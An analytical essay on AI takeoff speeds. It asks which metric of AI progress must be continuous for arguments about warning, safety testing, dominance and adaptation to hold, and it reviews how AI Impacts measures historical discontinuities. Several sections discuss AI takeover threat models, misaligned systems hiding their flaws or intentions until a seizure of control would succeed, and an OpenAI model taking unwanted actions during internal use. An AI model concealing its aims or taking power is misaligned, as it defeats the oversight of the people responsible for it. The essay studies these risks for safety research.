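# Which measure of AI progress must be continuous for the continuity claim to matter

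## What was claimed in 2018, and why the claim needs a metric

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from useful tools to matching, and then far exceeding, human abilities. Researchers have disagreed for years about how sudden it would be. Some expect a jump, perhaps inside a single laboratory and with little warning. Others hold that very powerful AI will follow a series of slightly weaker systems, each of which already matters a great deal. The best-known statements of this second view, the continuity claim, appeared in February 2018 in an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and on a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and likely course of AI.

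Progress is always progress in a particular quantity, such as a test score, an amount of computing, or a sum of money. That quantity, with its unit and scale, is a metric, and the same months of AI development can look smooth in one metric and abrupt in another.

Two OpenAI models of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, score 162 and 166 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on the same index. But on another composite, the Intelligence Index, both OpenAI models score 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

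The same step looks very different on a test of hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a company network called Zero Energy without planting any way in, and had the models look for one on their own. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how the public versions would perform, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12. The title of the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) reflects these results.

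Some of that abruptness comes from counting only completed runs, which gives a model that gets most of the way into the network the same score as one that gets nowhere. The test is also new, so there is no earlier trend to compare the jump with. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an intermediate change when the same two models were set to attack real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved a challenge in the top category. Depending on the measure, then, the step from one model to the next was nothing, four points, a doubling, or a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. These results are all valid but measure different things, so anyone who says that AI progress is continuous has to say which measure they mean.

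### The two texts of February 2018

Both texts concern the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no single agreed definition. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) uses the term for AI that can perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many narrow ones working together. Superintelligence is AI that very significantly surpasses people at those tasks.

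Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, asked whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world, and this worry was behind the AI Impacts page. The existing debate had disappointed her because hardly anyone in it seemed to change their mind, and she began collecting, in writing, the reasons to expect a sudden jump near AGI. She noted that Christiano had "basically the same idea at the same time", and her post and his essay are both dated 24 February. She thought smooth progress would make a takeover less likely, though not impossible.

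The collection became AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Across technology in general, single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare, and AI Impacts had verified around five. The page then goes through eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception, including the gap between humans and other apes, the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, and the possibility that AI will improve itself. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but still called the question open. Its claim was that nobody had yet given a good reason to expect a jump, which is weaker than claiming that a jump will not happen.

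The thesis is also incomplete, because AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes "some progress metric" well above what the past trend would predict, without saying which metric. One of the eleven entries is about this omission. According to that entry, technical progress might be continuous while a related quantity, such as economic value or the ability to take over the world, still jumps. For example, boats can improve gradually, yet there is a day when one can first reach the next island. AI Impacts answers with an argument about where people direct their effort, and rates the objection weak.

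Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues for a slightly different claim, a "slow takeoff" in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This claim is about the order and pace of events, whereas AI Impacts asks about departures from a trend. AI Impacts concedes that a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next a little faster would not strictly count as a discontinuity, though it could seem much like one to people living through it. So someone could fully accept the AI Impacts thesis and still expect a takeoff that Christiano would call fast.

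### Two premises about two quantities

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduces much of Christiano's essay. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, responded to the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano. What Christiano calls the basic argument is that there will probably be a slightly worse AI before there is an incredibly intelligent one, and that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with "growth (almost) as fast and military capabilities (almost) as great".

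The first premise is about capability, or what the system can do, and the second is about impact, or what happens in the world because of it. Let *C* be the capability of the best AI and *g*(*C*) the effect on the world of an AI with that capability. The first premise is that before *C* reaches some very high level *C*\*, it passes through *C*\* − ε, where ε is small. The second is that *g*(*C*\* − ε) is nearly as large as *g*(*C*\*). Together they imply that most of the effect on the world occurs before the most capable system exists.

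Without the second premise, the first implies nothing about effects. If the boat's range increases from 95 to 100 kilometres, or about 5%, and the nearest island is 98 kilometres away, then the slightly worse boat came first, as the first premise requires, but reached no islands. The function *g* has a step in it, and making *C* smoother will not remove it.

The two sentences also don't specify how long the slightly worse AI is around before the better one replaces it, so an interval of two hours would satisfy the first premise as well as one of two years. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano gives an interval and part of the link from capability to impact. He argues that if a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum for an AI that could "merely radically transform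 the world", because of the profits to be made in between. He makes the same argument about weapons. If the final system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, then a rival could have spent less money earlier on a weaker system and gained a large military advantage.

This is an argument from incentives, like Christiano's more general point that developers try to make AI useful and so leave few large gains unclaimed. It makes the second premise plausible wherever half the money buys roughly half the effect, but that relationship is in dispute. Yudkowsky calls the second premise "a massively invalid reasoning step". He replies that the point about profits holds only if there are no unsmooth parts in "the tech curve, the cognition curve, or the environment curve", whereas Christiano's short statement of the argument allows for only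 one curve.

### Why "slow" means sooner

In a section of the essay headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano says that on the slow view AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". The word "slow" has caused a good deal of confusion because it suggests nearly the opposite, that people will have decades to adjust or even that AI will never have much effect.

Suppose AI's effect on the world is plotted as two curves, one for a fast takeoff and one for a slow takeoff, and both reach the same height on the day superintelligence arrives. The fast curve stays low until just before that day, while the slow curve must have been climbing for years. The slow curve is therefore higher until that day, as *Davidson on takeoff speeds* also points out.

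Yudkowsky thinks the drawing is rigged because it gives both curves the same arrival date. In his version, the slow curve begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the top later. Slow-takeoff views would then usually put the large effects further from 2021, when he was writing, than fast-takeoff views do. He seems to be right about calendar dates, but Christiano's remark holds if "sooner" means sooner relative to superintelligence, which is the sense his argument needs.

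It needs that sense because, he says, the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, not after. On the fast view, as he describes it, weaker systems may have significant effects, but nothing comparable to those of superintelligent AI, and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%. On his own view, extremely powerful AI arrives "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". Davidson also places the crux in the period before superintelligence. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson measures from an earlier point, when AI is still below human level but already has an enormous effect.

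### From compute to power

In a 2021 conversation, Christiano asked whether one could at least measure how fast AI systems were improving from year to year. Yudkowsky said obviously not, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing needed for a given task falls, or holding resources fixed and tracking the quality of the output or the revenue. For the board game Go, he suggested plotting Elo, a rating of playing strength, against time or research spending. Yudkowsky agreed that the fall in computing needed for a task would be a cool thing to measure, but he saw no obvious connection to anything important.

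Yudkowsky and Christiano were talking about different places on one chain of causes. It begins with what developers put in and ends with what people fear:

1. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so Davidson multiplies the two together as "effective compute". An operation with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020.
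2. Training loss is the model's average error when it predicts text. Training consists in pushing this number down.
3. Success at tasks is what benchmarks record, from exam questions to break-ins at Zero Energy.
4. Usefulness is what people can get done with the system, and revenue is what they pay for it.
5. World output is the value of all goods and services produced in a year.
6. Strategic power is the ability to prevail over others in a conflict, with decisive strategic advantage at the far end.

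Christiano's first premise is about roughly the third item and his second is about the last two, so his argument works only if smoothness carries over through all the items in between.

Davidson's model covers a good part of the chain. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of cognitive tasks, which raises output and speeds up research. These gains then help fund and develop more and better compute. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and his best guess is that an AI able to do all of them needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20%. In his simulations, the median time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the tasks to AI that could automate them all is about three years. The model is useful for showing how the links could fit together, but it is poor evidence that they are smooth, because it assumes that capabilities improve continuously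 with research effort. It also leaves out the end of the chain. It can be used to estimate when the economy will be growing by 30% a year, but not when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, which may matter more for who ends up in control.

The longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly their effect on the world grows, from significant to something on the scale of the industrial revolution. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of the economy and ease only over decades, so that impact grows slowly even after capability has risen quickly. Physical limits also hold back impact.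 In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with a fixed stock of machines and technology raises output only about fourfold. Impact could also accelerate more than capability, if more advanced systems spread through the economy faster than their predecessors did. At the extreme, rules could block nearly all economic effects until an AI that nobody controls forcibly takes power.

Smaller gaps of this kind are already visible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that top its own capabilities index, which shows a gap between the third and fourth items on the list. Cyberattacks show a gap further down the list. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency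 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Yet the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and their tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks and cheap, capable open models, so the growth in harm had little to do with the record scores of the best systems.

Impact also covers several quantities. Davidson expects takeoff speed to differ between the economy, military power and technology, depending on how much regulation and scarce equipment hold each back. He measures impact mainly by GDP, partly because GDP has tended to correlate with military power. Christiano's second premise covers both growth and military capability, and it could turn out to be true of only one.

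## What the continuity claim is used to show, and what each use needs to be smooth

In March 2025 OpenAI based its approach to safety on the continuity claim. The company had once thought of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* instead treats the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argued that if progress came in a jump, a developer could only practise for that moment, and so would have to treat today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI treated GPT-2 this way, at first withholding the early language model for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, OpenAI expects to learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so it releases its models step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

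Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that this reasoning inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, asked what "continuous" meant. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* considers AI Impacts' trend-based sense. That sense is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's expectation that within a few years AI would begin to make the world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". MIRI thought the expectation reasonable, but only because of new processes, such as AI improving itself, that extending existing trendlines would not predict. It added that being able to predict an insane situation doesn't make it safe.

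People draw at least four conclusions from continuity: that society will see AGI coming, that developers can test their safety methods on weaker systems, that no company or country will get far ahead of the rest, and that institutions will have time to adapt. Each conclusion depends on a different quantity changing gradually.

### A broken trend, a fast rate and a short time

The word "discontinuity" covers three things that can occur separately. Progress can break from its earlier trend. It can be fast, meaning the curve is steep, whether or not the trend has broken. It can also take little calendar time.

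Image generation shows that one of the first two can hold without the other. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, which train a network that makes images against one that detects fakes, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, after fast but continuous progress, they produced nearly photographic ones. Each paper made minor improvements and used more computing, so no project leapt far ahead of the others.

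A feedback loop can make the contrast much starker. Suppose world output doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one, and the doubling time keeps halving. This is hyperbolic growth, which roughly fits world output over the past ten thousand years. A forecaster who knew the rule would never see a break in the trend. The takeoff would even count as slow in Christiano's sense, because the four-year doubling ends in year 12 and the one-year doubling ends in year 15. Yet every later doubling would fall within the sixteenth year, until some physical limit stopped the growth.

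Even a very steep slope differs from a step because it has systems partway up. How much those systems help depends on what is on the horizontal axis. Suppose a new training algorithm brings a model to the level of a preschooler on the first day of training and past every human on the second. Capability has passed through every level in between, so the run is continuous in training effort. But the public gets no warning, institutions get no time to respond, and the owner has no rivals. The only remaining benefit is that the developers could notice what was happening and halt the run, if they were already watching for it and were willing to stop while competitors carried on. The Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero show a milder version of this. Their progress looks much less like a jump when plotted against training effort than against the date.

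Many people unknowingly carry an assumption about continuity from one variable to the next. Someone who expects AI reasoning to suddenly become more general will usually also expect a sudden takeoff and a sudden failure of safety methods, although none of these implies the others. This may be why the dispute has moved so little, since a single new data point rarely changes a habit of thought that someone applies to every variable.

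### Will anyone see it coming?

Warning depends on what people outside the laboratories can see, and on whether they take it as a reason to act. Smooth progress may not provide that warning, and a break in the trend might itself alarm people, though perhaps too late. Continuous but fast progress might also alarm them, because the world would be visibly changing in strange ways. If progress is continuous and slow over a long period, people could get used to each change in turn and never become alarmed. If a laboratory keeps its best systems private, its own progress can be smooth while the public sees nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once.

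Someone also has to have picked out the smooth curve beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Yudkowsky's reply that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once one knows which metric to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. A historian can fit the Wright brothers' first flight into an account of long, steady progress in transport, but someone in 1903 could not have used that account to predict the flight. To use a graph as a warning, someone has to know in advance what will happen when it reaches a certain level.

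If warnings do come, they change what safety researchers should do now. In a fast takeoff, the risk that AI takes over never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the few people who already worry about it will do most of the relevant research. They should try to solve the technical problem itself. In a slow takeoff, versions of the problem turn up in ordinary products, and companies put large numbers of people to work on them. The people who worried early can contribute most now by working on whatever this much bigger future workforce would neglect, so they have to guess which problems will be obvious to whom, and when. Astral Codex Ten applies similar reasoning to policy, arguing that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less one should focus on getting every technical detail right ahead of time, and the more on being able to steer governments and companies.

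All this assumes that a misaligned system, one that pursues something other than what its developers intended, will look misaligned. Training may instead hide the misalignment. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a model with a hidden flaw gets better ratings than one with a visible flaw. Commercial pressure also favors models whose flaws are hidden. The systems that seem most successful at any given time may therefore be the ones whose problems are hardest to see, and the takeover risk would then be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

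Facebook's news feed gives some support to both sides. Its users could tell that the feed was optimized for clicks, and the company came under pressure to change it, so people do notice slight misalignment in something they use every day. But the pressure came from effects people had noticed. If the feed also had effects that nobody traced back to it, no one complained about those, and repeated fixes to the visible problems would have left them in place or added to them. The example can't show how large the hidden share is, but it does show that the quantity that has to rise gradually is the number of failures people detect, which can stay flat while capability climbs.

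### Trying out safety methods on weaker systems

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment uses the continuity claim to show that developers get more than one try. If capability grows continuously, there will be systems between today's and the dangerous ones. Suppose a laboratory regularly tests a model for deception while training it. On the continuous view, the model won't go from very bad at deception to dangerously good at it in a single training step. At some point it will have deceptive tendencies but be bad at acting on them, and its developers can then study the problem, test remedies and show the evidence to sceptics.

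Weaker systems could also help to supervise stronger ones. Each new system would be only a little more capable than the systems checking it, which would have passed their own predecessors' checks. This might work even in a very fast takeoff, because it depends on the capability gap between one system and the next and hardly at all on the time between them. A discontinuity would break the scheme by making a new system too much more capable than its supervisors. Researchers who expect a discontinuity therefore have reason to prefer methods that get a system's values right on the first attempt.

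However, the gap that matters here is in whatever property makes the method work, and that property need not change in step with capability. Suppose a system would seize control if it could. It gains nothing from an attempt that would fail, so its conduct stays perfect as its capabilities rise and changes only when an attempt would succeed. The usual answer is that clumsy attempts will come before competent ones, and that developers can learn from the clumsy ones. This seems plausible unless systems learn to hide their intentions before they learn to take power, in which case there may be no clumsy attempts to learn from.

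OpenAI has since had a milder case of safety tests falling behind. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, checking what outcome each sequence was working towards as well as whether each action was allowed, and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

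The company rightly counts this as a point in favour of iterative deployment, since the failures were visible, they happened during limited use, and there was time to stop. But the old tests fell short because real tasks had become longer than the test tasks, and an index of general capability would not have shown that. Iterative deployment would have helped much less if the first failure had been irreversible.

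Lessons from weak systems can also be too narrow to apply to stronger ones. The developer of a self-driving car might fix its misbehaviour with a thousand separate patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car would then behave well most of the time, but the patches would be useless for anything except cars. An industry could do a vast amount of such safety work during a slow takeoff and still be little better prepared for AGI.

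### The leader's advantage

Continuity bears most directly on whether one party could come to dominate. AI Impacts lists three things that a discontinuity on the way to AGI would make more likely: a decisive strategic advantage for one party, a single important moment of deployment, and other very sudden surprises. It says the first two "arguably" require some large discontinuity, so how much effort to spend preparing for them depends on how likely a discontinuity is. The "arguably" is needed because Grace concedes that a takeover could happen "without a step change in anything".

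This conclusion requires the gap in power between the leader and everyone else to stay small. Smooth progress in the technology doesn't guarantee that. Rifles became more accurate decade by decade, apparently without any surprising leap, but the countries that could manufacture them still had a large strategic advantage over those that could not. The timing of a jump also matters, because rivals have time to catch up if it comes well before AGI but may not if it comes at AGI or just before it.

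A lead in time grows more valuable as progress speeds up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that a leading project could win without any discontinuity. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, a six-month lead is equivalent to between 5 and 50 years of industrial-era progress. Companies can plausibly keep secrets for six months. They might also help preserve their lead by no longer publishing their research while still using everyone else's. The review concedes that a key argument in the original essay was "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version, so the case is less secure than these figures make it appear. How far ahead a project must be to dominate also depends on how capability turns into power.

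A world without a dominant actor is not necessarily safe either. Astral Codex Ten points out that a single actor with the first transformative AI would have complete control over the process and, if it were smart, could do everything right without lobbying governments. With many actors, each might deploy systems it suspects are misaligned, because they mostly follow instructions and make a lot of money. Each deployment would add only a little risk, but together the systems could eventually become strong enough to take control, even if no company ever had a large lead over the others.

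### Time to adapt

OpenAI also hopes that iterative deployment will "give society time to adapt to changes", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Whether it does depends on how much change people have to absorb per year, and we can infer very little about that from smoothness alone. A smooth takeoff may even leave people less time to adapt. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff will, on average, be faster in calendar time, because AI helps to develop better AI from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff hardly anybody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end.

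Some institutional work takes a roughly fixed number of years. Governments have to draft and approve laws, and researchers have to refine arguments, write textbooks and win over colleagues, which took decades for evolution and plate tectonics. However long a takeoff lasts, it is too short if making AI safe takes even a year longer. If the safety problems have no easy solutions and competition rules out a pause, two years of perfectly smooth progress might pass with little done to make AI safe, while thirty years would leave time for much more.

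It can still be reasonable to give up some time before a takeoff to gain more time during it. Regulators mostly respond to things that already exist, and safety researchers learn more from experiments on powerful systems than from speculation about them. AI systems that fall just short of AGI might also do a great deal of research in a few months. How good the trade is depends on how much time is gained for each month given up, and on whether anybody uses the extra time.

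Gradual change also alters the world institutions have to deal with, well before the greatest dangers arrive. Partly for that reason, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is not unambiguously safer, although it seems more likely to end well overall. Plans made today may fit a sudden takeoff better than a gradual one, because a sudden takeoff would begin under roughly today's politics, which a gradual one would have time to change.

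### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Continuity matters only for its effects, so one could define a slow takeoff directly by the desired effects. Kokotajlo does this in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he lists five conditions and calls a takeoff slower the more fully they are met. He thinks world output could start to accelerate years before or after control is lost, so he applies the conditions to a "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major point of no return that AI might cause. After such a point, people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

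1. Warning shots are smaller failures of alignment that happen before any catastrophic one, and that people can learn from.
2. Heterogeneity means that the AI systems that matter differ from one another. If they were all adapted copies of one trained model, a flaw in that model could be in every one of them, and one system would be a poor check on another.
3. Risk awareness means that many more people are much more worried about AI than before. A warning shot that nobody interprets correctly would not produce it.
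4. Multipolarity means that progress is spread widely, instead of being concentrated in a few projects.
5. Craziness means that many important things are happening fast, and that new technology has made the strategic situation different from what people had expected.

The first and third conditions concern warning, the first and second concern safety testing, and the fourth concerns dominance. Craziness is harder to classify because it gives people a reason to act but makes it harder to know what to do. Kokotajlo expects that some conditions might hold without the others. For example, there could be plenty of warning shots even if one project is far ahead.

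None of the five conditions requires smooth progress in capability, though smooth progress would probably make several of them more likely. A natural sixth condition, closer to AI Impacts' concern with trends, would be that nobody builds an AI with some transformative ability at a time when most influential people think that ability very unlikely to appear within a year. Kokotajlo's definition has no precise test, a drawback he accepts, so two people could live through the same takeoff and disagree afterwards about whether it had been slow. He would rather try to make a relevant definition precise than start from a precise but irrelevant one.

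| Conclusion drawn from continuity | What has to change gradually | What would defeat the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Society will have warning | Abilities and failures that outsiders can see | Laboratories keep systems private, training hides failures, or people get used to each step |
| Developers can test safety methods on weaker systems | The property that makes each method work | The property vanishes between two systems of similar capability, or the first serious failure is irreversible |
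| No single actor will dominate | The leader's advantage in power over its rivals | A modest lead during very fast progress, or secrecy that stops rivals catching up |
| Institutions will have time to adapt | The amount of social change per calendar year | Growth that stays on trend but outpaces lawmaking and research |

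## How a jump is measured against an earlier trend

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. A single advance equal to twenty years of that progress is a twenty-year discontinuity. Using years makes it possible to compare ships, measured in tons, with chess programs, measured in rating points. However, every result depends on an estimate of the past rate, which can be hard to make.

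### From a metric to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search, carried out between about 2015 and 2019, for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions, such as Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton. They turned each suggestion into a metric. A better gin might increase the amount of cotton a worker gins in a day, lower the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or change the number of injuries, but not necessarily all of these abruptly. The researchers preferred metrics with good data and excluded any that someone could construct just to contain a jump, such as seltzer deliveries to one street around the time a household there discovered a cheap shop.

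AI Impacts next decides what the past trend was. It normally allows two shapes, a straight line or an exponential curve, and leans towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. The trend need not start with the first record. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the researchers might treat it as a straight line that begins in 1967. They take the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, without fitting a line to the points in between. They keep the old trend after one surprising point, but generally start a new, faster one after two in a row.

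The rest is arithmetic:

size in years = (new level − last level) ÷ past rate − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and the metric had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the levels.

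Because of the subtraction at the end, catching up to the earlier trend doesn't count as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress in one step, the measured jump is zero, even though the step might astonish everyone at the time.

AI Impacts reports a discontinuity when a jump equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls it large when it equals at least 100. Many of the historical records are sparse or noisy, so a new point can easily miss a trend line that was poorly supported. A researcher therefore also judges whether the point clearly departs from a well-established trend, and calls the discontinuity robust if it does.

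A point needs at least two earlier points to be measured as a jump, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with. AI Impacts also excludes metrics that start from zero, because they all show an infinitely large jump when they first rise, and most of these jumps are of no interest. For example, when a company makes its first scooter, the number of its scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate of zero.

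This exclusion could matter for AGI, which might be the first thing of its kind and might begin at a high level. For example, the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, with no series of narrower ones before it. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader metric that already had a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right in most cases, but somebody has to be tracking the broader metric. AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

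### The shape of the trend

Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on whether the analyst extends the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential. Suppose an index of AI capability rises by one point a year, and the value of a system doubles with each point, so that a system at 5 is worth 32 units and a system at 10 is worth 1,024. A developer then goes directly from 5 to 10. On the index this is five years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' lower bar. An analyst who looks only at value sees a rise of 992 units, after a rise of 16 in the past year. If the analyst extends last year's gain in a straight line, the jump equals 992 ÷ 16 = 62 years of progress, which is above that bar.

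The two results differ because the analyst changed the metric and then drew a new line. The size of a discontinuity is the year in which the past trend would have reached the new level, minus the year in which that level actually arrived. Applying the same increasing function to the levels and the trend doesn't change the size, because the trend still reaches the new level in the same year. One point a year on the index is the same trend as one doubling a year in value, so the five doublings from 32 to 1,024 take five years on either scale. But people often choose a trend by looking at a graph, and a straight line can look natural on whichever scale they plotted.

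AI Impacts would probably have treated the value curve as exponential and avoided the mistake. Its two standard shapes work less well when growth is faster than exponential, as it was for ship sizes in the nineteenth century.

In 1858 Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, an iron passenger ship with about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest Royal Navy warships, because there was no long record for ships in general. The substitute is reasonable, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. The warship record grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, reaching the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the discontinuity is 416 years. Measured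 by displacement, or weight, it is 407 years. If the trend is instead assumed to be a straight line through the same two tonnage records, the discontinuity is nearly 1,800 years.

But the warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, not exponentially. A plot of 1 divided by the cube of their tonnage is a roughly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, when the trend predicts infinitely large ships. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of this trend by tonnage, or 13 by displacement. The tonnage figure could not have been much larger, because the trend predicted ships of any size, however large, within 11 years.

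The hyperbola fitted the past better. Royal Navy tonnage has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years when measured against the usual straight or exponential trends, and none when measured against the hyperbola. But the hyperbola was a very poor forecast, since no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899 or in gross tonnage until 1901. The figure of about 400 years therefore seems a better guide to how unusual the ship was, although it comes from a curve that fitted the earlier records less well.

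Nuño Sempere's separate investigation, *Discontinuous Progress*, measured the ship by length. At 211 metres it was nearly twice as long as its predecessors, and Sempere counts this as a discontinuity of about 40 years, close to the 41 years that passed before anyone built a longer ship. The time that rivals take to catch up is a useful check because it doesn't depend on choosing a curve, but nobody can know it when the jump happens.

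### The starting date

The Eiffel Tower was 300 metres tall when it opened in 1889, 131 metres taller than the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* compares it with two lists of records. The tower is a discontinuity of about 10,000 years in the list of the tallest structures ever built, and of 54 years in the list of the tallest freestanding structures standing at the time.

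The Washington Monument comes just before the tower on both lists, so the gain is 131 metres on each, and only the past rate differs. Lincoln Cathedral set an all-time record in 1311 that lasted more than five hundred years, and from about 10,000 BC to 1884 the all-time record rose by an average of only 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate, a gain of 131 metres takes roughly 9,450 years. But several of the tallest church spires had since suffered damage, and nobody had replaced them, so the tallest structure still standing was shorter than the all-time record. A new series of records began from this lower height, and between 1874 and 1884 the record in that series rose from 147 to 169 metres, or 2.2 metres a year. At this rate the tower's gain takes 59 years, and subtracting the five years since the Washington Monument leaves 54.

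Grace (2020) seems right to have judged the 54-year discontinuity robust but not the 10,000-year one. When a record has hardly moved for centuries, its average rate is a poor basis for predicting progress, and dividing by such a small rate can turn even modest progress into thousands of years. A very large number of years can therefore be weaker evidence of a jump than a smaller number.

Neither list is wrong. The all-time list records what people had ever built, while the list of standing structures is closer to the competition builders in the 1880s were taking part in.

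### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts examined two records from AI, and neither contains a discontinuity of ten years. *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so regular that a four-year discontinuity in 2008 stands out. That discontinuity was partly an artefact, because the association had begun to run some programs on faster computers around the time a new version of Rybka took the lead. The AI Impacts page of 2018, using the same list, had put a jump in 2007 at a little over five years. If this was the same jump, the two estimates of its size differ by a year or more, even though the list is one of the cleanest records available.

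The smoothness also depends on the scale. The list uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Equal steps in Elo therefore multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by equal factors, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Human ability is also not a special point on the Elo scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the press widely covered this as the moment when machines overtook people, but the programs on the list kept improving at much the same rate.

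Image recognition is a much less clear case. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs, with an error rate of 16.4%. Nobody had got below 25% before. Many people in AI remember this as the moment when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took off. But AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the discontinuity at only three, four or six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the scale.

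When the contest began in 2010, the best error rate was 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In 2011 it fell 2.4 percentage points to 25.8%. At that rate, the further 9.4 points that AlexNet gained a year later would have taken almost four years, so the discontinuity is about three years. AI Impacts doubts that error rates fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than going from 2% to 1%. Extending the trend in the logarithm of the error rate instead gives a discontinuity of four years, and extending the trend in 1 divided by the error rate gives six.

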